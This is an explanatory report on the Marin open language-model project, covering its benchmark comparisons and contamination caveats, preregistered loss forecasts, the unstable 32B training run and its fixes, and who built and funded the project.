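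In 2025 Google wrote that Marin 8B had beaten Llama on 14 of 19 benchmarks, while Hall wrote in 2026 that it had "matched or exceeded" Llama on 16. Both counts are correct because Marin 8B won 14, tied on COPA and LAMBADA, and lost on GPQA, OpenBookQA and WSC. The 19 benchmarks are not fully independent, since they include three forms of MMLU and two of HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. Some of the wins were tiny, such as 74.5 to 74.4 on WinoGrande. Against OLMo 2, Marin 8B won 16 and lost three.

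The training data affects the comparison in two ways. First, the team deliberately included training questions from benchmarks. Starling's data contained mathematics sets with GSM8K's training questions and problems modelled on them, and 3% of it was FLAN, which draws on many existing benchmarks. Training on such questions doesn't reveal the test answers, but it gives a model practice in that kind of problem. Jellyfish left out most of this mathematics data, and after it the model scored 50.9 on GSM8K, well below Llama's 56.8. In a side run that added the data, the score rose to 61.1, so the win over Llama on GSM8K probably came from the practice. Without GSM8K, Marin beats Llama on 13 of 18 benchmarks and has an average lead of 1.2 points. OLMo 2, which had much of the same data, still scored higher than Marin on GSM8K.

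Second, some of the test questions were in the web text. The retrospective attaches "an asterisk" to all the results for this reason, and adds that Llama 3 has the same problem. The team opened issue 1321 to measure the overlap. Until someone has measured it for both models, nobody can tell which one it helped more. The scores support Hall's view that the model matched Llama 3.1 8B, but a lead of about one point is too small to show that Marin 8B was better.

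Marin has since begun removing test material before training. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a filter that drops any document sharing an exact run of 13 words with a benchmark answer. Because it relies on exact matches, it won't catch a reworded question. The filter removed 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the original collection.

The version of Marin 8B that the team fine-tuned for conversation did less well. It averaged 43.8 on a separate set of ten tests, against 50.0 for Tulu, the Allen Institute's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1. It beat Meta's own version, which averaged 39.8, but only because Meta's model scored 0.6 on a programming test after failing to follow the required answer format. Without that test and another on which OLMo had similar trouble, Meta's version led by 46.8 to 46.2.

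### Preregistration in practice

Marin 8B isn't an example of preregistration. Marin writes that the model's five training phases "were not planned in advance". The team chose its first learning-rate schedule partly because it could keep training for as long as it liked "without needing to pre-register cooldowns". Another Marin experiment found that a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along a curve towards a fixed end, gave the best results, but the team didn't know when the 8B run would end. The index lists an attempt to predict the run's performance from smaller models but gives no conclusion. The public record therefore helps explain why the team changed course, but it can't show whether the team knew in advance what would work.

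The smaller experiments followed the procedure more closely, since each had a stated question and usually a control. Marin later began publishing numerical predictions for large runs. The first success was the forecast Hall reported as accurate to within 0.2%, which concerned Delphi, a family of models of increasing size. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team used the losses of the smaller models to predict the loss of the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens.

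The 129B model that followed was a harder test because it was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters (here 16 billion) for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast as 2.252, and the final loss was lower. Hall puts the error within 1%, so the loss must have been between about 2.23 and 2.25. If this is the usual average per token, the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of 10.5% to 10.8%. Dial reports that Snowball, trained on ten times as many tokens, also came within 1% of its target.

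The team prepared much more for the 535B model than it had for Marin 8B, publishing a forecast and plans for handling problems. According to Huxiu, if trouble came in the first quarter of the run, the team might shorten the training and adjust the learning rate and data to fit. In some of the test models, the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly each batch of text pushes on the weights, rose during the first 40% of training and then fell, so the same pattern in the large run would be normal and not a reason to stop it.

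Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) specifies the measure as the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well a model predicts text from many sources. The forecast was a lower bound on performance, because the team intended to improve the model during training. A result worse than the forecast would count against the team's method, but a better one would be harder to interpret, since it could come from the improvements or from an overly cautious forecast.

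On 3 September, about two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was "lining up with our predictions". Pretraining finished on 5 November, almost four weeks before the date Open Athena had given. Hall's early assessment can't replace a comparison of the predictions with the final score, because the team changed the run after it started. Dial's loss chart marks a new method of moving data between chips, two changes to the data mix and two increases in the length of text the model could handle.

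Changes to the data are a particular problem for a Paloma forecast. During Kestrel, Marin 8B's loss on some of Paloma's texts rose when the team lengthened the periods of low learning rate. The team found that those texts ended in a space, which its training data did not. The loss on another part of Paloma went up in Jellyfish and down in Starling, and the team suspected differences in formatting there too. A new data mix can thus change the score without making the model much better or worse at anything else. To test the original forecast properly, someone would have to estimate the effect of each change. The public settings and charts give outsiders a starting point for doing so.

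Publishing a forecast may also influence what a lab builds. Dial writes that a forecast is only meaningful if the team chooses an architecture it expects to scale predictably. A design very different from the 129B model and Snowball would have needed a larger advantage to justify it, because the evidence of stability from those runs would no longer have applied. This caution was sensible for a run with a December deadline. But Marin also invites people to try new architectures, and a large run with a public forecast is poorly suited to testing one whose behaviour nobody can yet predict.

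## Who built Marin and what it depended on

Marin's launch post has 22 authors, but only one person worked on the project full-time. Google lent the chips used to train Marin's models. Two papers list all 22 authors in their references: *Puro-2B* (2026), on training a small language model cheaply, and *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects.

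### The launch team

Hall is first in the list and Liang last, places that in computer science usually go to the person who did most of the work and to the senior professor. Liang directed CRFM and co-founded Together AI and Simile AI. Common Crawl's *Percy Liang* also lists him as an adviser to Common Crawl, the non-profit whose web archive supplied the raw text for DCLM and Nemotron-CC.

Hall was research engineering lead at Stanford HAI. He had earlier co-founded Semantic Machines, a conversational AI company that Microsoft bought, according to his online profile on The Org, *David Hall*. He was evidently the main author of the Marin 8B retrospective, which uses "I" in several places, once with his GitHub username beside it. The model card also gives his address for questions.

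After Hall, the byline lists Ahmed Ahmed, Christopher Chou, Abhinav Garg, Rohith Kuditipudi, Will Held, Nikil Ravi, Herumb Shandilya and Jason Wang, in nearly alphabetical order. A second alphabetical sequence starts with Jason Bolton, Siddharth Karamcheti, Suhas Kotha, Tony Lee and Nelson Liu, continues with Joel Niklaus, Ashwin Ramaswami and Kamyar Salahi, and ends with Kaiyue Wen, Chi Heem Wong, Sherry Yang and Ivan Zhou. The order suggests a core group of eight and a wider group of twelve, though neither is labeled. Zhou had introduced Levanter with Hall and Liang in 2023, and Held later prepared the data for the 535B model. Neither the byline nor the main 8B documents record what most of the others did. The model card credits only "the Marin team at Stanford CRFM".

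Hall complained in 2026 about "enormous author lists where it's hard to tell who actually did what". Marin's launch post had the same problem on a smaller scale. A patient reader could work out some of the missing credits from GitHub, because Marin asks that every issue have one person responsible for it.

The long list is compatible with a staff of one, because Hall was counting full-time jobs, while a byline includes everyone who did some of the work, and many university researchers work on several projects at once. Google's post on the 32B model describes a team that was "down to one full time research engineer" by June 2025, with a few PhD students advising when their dissertations allowed. "Down to" implies that more people had worked full-time before that summer, but Hall writes as if there had been one full-time employee since 2024. Perhaps students had worked full-time without being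 employees.

### Google's chips

Marin acknowledges on its Hugging Face page that the project "wouldn't be possible" without the TPU Research Cloud, Google's programme for lending chips to researchers. The first loan was 512 TPU v5e cores, in two connected groups, or slices, of 256. Hall called it a dramatic jump in the team's resources. According to Marin's 8B retrospective, the team chose seven to eight billion parameters for its first model mostly because these reserved chips could train a model of that size for long enough. When Google later provided a v4-2048 slice, with 2,048 cores of an older type, the team immediately moved the training run to it.

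Google gained a showcase for its products. Srikanth Kilaru, who wrote the July 2025 article with Hall, was a senior product manager for Google's machine-learning software. Kilaru and Hall describe five engineering problems, each solved with JAX or something built on it, and end by inviting readers to contribute to JAX as well as to Marin. The article is partly an advertisement, and so is the later post on Google's open-source blog, which calls the TPU infrastructure "rock-solid". That doesn't make the article's technical claims wrong, and Hall had chosen JAX for Levanter two years before the article.

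Marin depended more on the loan than on the kind of chip. Kilaru and Hall report that the software ran about as well on GPUs, but the team had no comparable supply of them in 2025.

### The 32B run

The team started training a 32-billion-parameter model in June 2025, when many of the students were away. The one researcher looking after it worked mainly on other Marin projects. Hall later wrote that they had "yolo'd the hypers", meaning they had guessed the training settings.

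The run began on four v5p-512 slices that Google could take back at any time. According to Marin's retrospective on the 32B model, spare capacity shrank, and the team was down to three slices by step 18,500 of an eventual 192,000. Three slices could not evenly split the 8,192 passages of text used in each training step, so the team cut the number to 7,680. By step 21,010, the v5p chips were no longer reliably available, and the run moved to the v4-2048 slice, where it stayed.

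The model itself was also unstable, with its loss jumping far more often than the 8B model's had. The team noticed that jumps usually followed a large gradient norm. Typical values were around 0.2 and the software allowed up to 1.0, so the team lowered the limit to 0.2. When that failed, it limited unusually large updates to the weights, and then skipped some updates. At one point someone accidentally switched off one of these protections for several thousand steps, which may have made the problem worse. By step 80,000 the jumps had become unavoidable. The withdrawal of the earlier chips is an unlikely cause, because the run had by then been on its stable, reserved machine for almost 59,000 steps.

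The team first tried to rescue the model without changing its design. In a procedure it called "necromancy", it rebuilt the optimiser's internal state from the last good version, which stabilised training for a few thousand steps. It also tried a different optimiser, Muon, but the loss eventually began to climb.

A change to attention solved the problem. In attention, the model compares numbers from one token (the query) with numbers from others (the keys). If these numbers grow very large, small changes can alter the result sharply. QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before the comparison. The team added it to the half-trained model, keeping the existing weights. The loss rose at first but recovered within about ten billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps, and the jumps disappeared. Other laboratories had already reported that QK-Norm helped. Marin's researchers had considered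 it at the start but left it out because the 8B model and a trial with 70 billion parameters had been stable without it, a decision they blame on "hubris" in the retrospective.

The team also had to run the final cooldown twice, because the data for the first run included test questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. The team had already changed its software to exclude them, but an older copy of the dataset was still stored on the cluster. Strangely, the leak lowered the model's GSM8K score, which was about 22 points below that of the weakest model in the comparison. The leaked questions lacked the calculation tags used in the standard test, and the team concluded that the model had learned the untagged version and so assigned a very low probability to the tagged one.

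The other fault was in the shuffling. To find the next piece of training text, the software used the formula

p(x) = (a × x + b) mod N

where x is the place in the training order, N is the number of pieces, and a and b are fixed numbers. This visits every piece once and needs no stored list. But if a is small, consecutive pieces come from nearby parts of the collection and may resemble each other. The team switched to a method that scrambles the digits of x more thoroughly, replaced the mathematics data and repeated the cooldown. By the usual rule of thumb, the discarded attempt had used about 2 × 10²³ operations, a third of the computing for the whole of Marin 8B.

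The finished model beat OLMo 2 32B, the previous best fully open-source base model, on 32 of 42 tasks, according to the post on Google's blog. Marin's retrospective uses a smaller set of 19 tests, of which the model won 14. Marin ran these tests itself:

| Model | What the developer released | Average of 19 tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 32B | Weights, code and data | 65.2 | 69.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Weights, code and data | 63.2 | 76.4 |
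| Gemma 3 27B | Weights | 65.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Weights | 68.1 | 89.3 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 | Weights and much of the data | 68.6 | 84.1 |

Marin 32B was the best of the fully open models, but a much smaller model from Nvidia had a higher average score, largely because it was much better at mathematics and programming. A month later, a much larger team released OLMo 3 32B, another fully open model, which tied with Marin 32B overall and was comfortably ahead in mathematics and programming.

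The run took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as Marin 8B and a little under half as many as planned for the 535B model. The post on Google's blog concludes that training such a model "isn't about heroics". Nine months later, Hall wrote that one full-time employee was "actually not enough to babysit a large training run" on makeshift infrastructure, and that Marin had depended on "improvisation and heroics". Hall's later account fits the retrospective better than the blog post does.

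### Who contributed from outside

Marin had invited anyone to contribute, and the best-documented outside help in its first months was advice. Marin thanks Elie Bakouch, Lucas Nestler, Omead Pooladzandi, Alec Radford, Luca Soldaini and Evan Walters for their suggestions about the 32B model's loss. Soldaini suggested skipping bad updates, and Marin modelled its version on OLMo's code. They were all experienced enough to recognise the problem and could give useful advice without access to the chips.

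There is less evidence that outsiders contributed data. The recipe for the 32B model includes Marin's own datasets and collections from Nvidia, the Allen Institute and others, but none is identified as an outsider's submission to Datashop. Any laboratory can use published collections, so their inclusion is little evidence that their publishers participated in Marin. Xu, who logged the speedrun entries at four model sizes, was not an author of the launch post. That alone doesn't show that Xu was an outsider, since several people who later joined the staff weren't authors either.

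Huxiu counted members of the wider community among the launch authors, while Feuer saw no substantial outside contributions before Snowball in 2026. Both can be right if the earlier contributions were small, and Feuer doesn't define "substantial". Feuer works on the project, though, and had little reason to play down its appeal. Outsiders may well have sent in minor code changes before then, but for more than a year "anyone can contribute" mainly described what the rules allowed.

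Feuer names three of the Snowball contributors. Harshit Varma, of the University of California, Berkeley, used a fine-tuning method called Plateau Dropping to make the model better at using the command line. Marianna Nezhurina, of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, trained it to correct its own mistakes. Donghyun Lee, also from Berkeley, worked on the software for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, and trained a version of the model specialised in coding.

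All three worked on post-training, which follows pretraining and usually takes far less computing. People can also try different methods on copies of the same model. The team tracked more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball. Marin concentrated on pretraining until 2026, which may be why outsiders found so little to do earlier.

Anyone could propose a pretraining experiment, but reviewers decided whether it would run on Marin's chips. Marin's guidelines assign each issue a priority, ranging from the current week to some later date, so even a welcome proposal could have to wait. Little computing capacity was left for other experiments during most of the 32B run, because that model occupied the v4-2048 slice.

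### Open Athena and the Huang grant

After the 32B run, Hall felt that Marin had gone about as far as it could with one employee and borrowed machines. Around that time Jeff Hammerbacher, the chief executive of Open Athena, offered to take the project in. He had founded the non-profit in 2024 with David Siegel, Mike Abbott and Jared Crooks to give academic researchers access to the most advanced AI. Hall wrote on 3 September 2026 that Marin had joined "just over a year" before, which puts the move in the summer of 2025.

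Over the following year the full-time staff grew from one to ten. They built Iris, which assigns work to chips around the world, and DataKit, which prepares training data. For the 535B model, Hall credits Larry Dial with the design and training recipe, Held with much of the data and evaluation, and Isaac Hodes with keeping the many experiments organised. Mark Muchane joined only weeks before the launch and worked on the data and the low-level training code.

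Hall missed most of the preparations. He was on holiday in Costa Rica when the chips arrived several weeks early, and then spent weeks ill with chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The others launched the run without him, whereas a year earlier, he wrote, he couldn't take a holiday without staying in touch.

The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation provided the computing for that run. Jen-Hsun (Jensen) Huang runs Nvidia. Open Athena announced the gift on 2 September 2026 without stating its value. Hall described it as support for Marin's computing "over the coming year", so Marin will need another source after that. The team had to move its software from Google's TPUs to Nvidia GPUs at the cloud company CoreWeave.

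Marin thus went from relying on one chip maker to relying on the family foundation of another chip maker's chief executive. There is no sign that either donor told the researchers what to study, but the hardware determined the size of the first model, and Feuer mentions that Snowball's design included compromises to suit TPUs. A salaried staff made Marin much less dependent on Hall, but its largest experiments still depended on gifts.

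### What stayed at Stanford

Liang kept his post at Stanford. The programme for his talk *Marin* (2026), given that April at the machine-learning conference ICLR, described him as a Stanford professor and Marin's creator. Hall moved to Open Athena, which by September 2026 employed every engineer who worked on Marin full-time. That does not rule out work by Stanford's professors and students, and Feuer still counted Stanford researchers among the insiders that October. But *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on open AI search systems, describes Marin's models as "now primarily developed by Open Athena".

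The project was probably easier to move because its main code was in its own GitHub account, marin-community. The Marin 8B model card links to that account for the experiments and data tools, and to CRFM's accounts for Levanter and the tokenizer. Open Athena released Snowball's weights under its own name.
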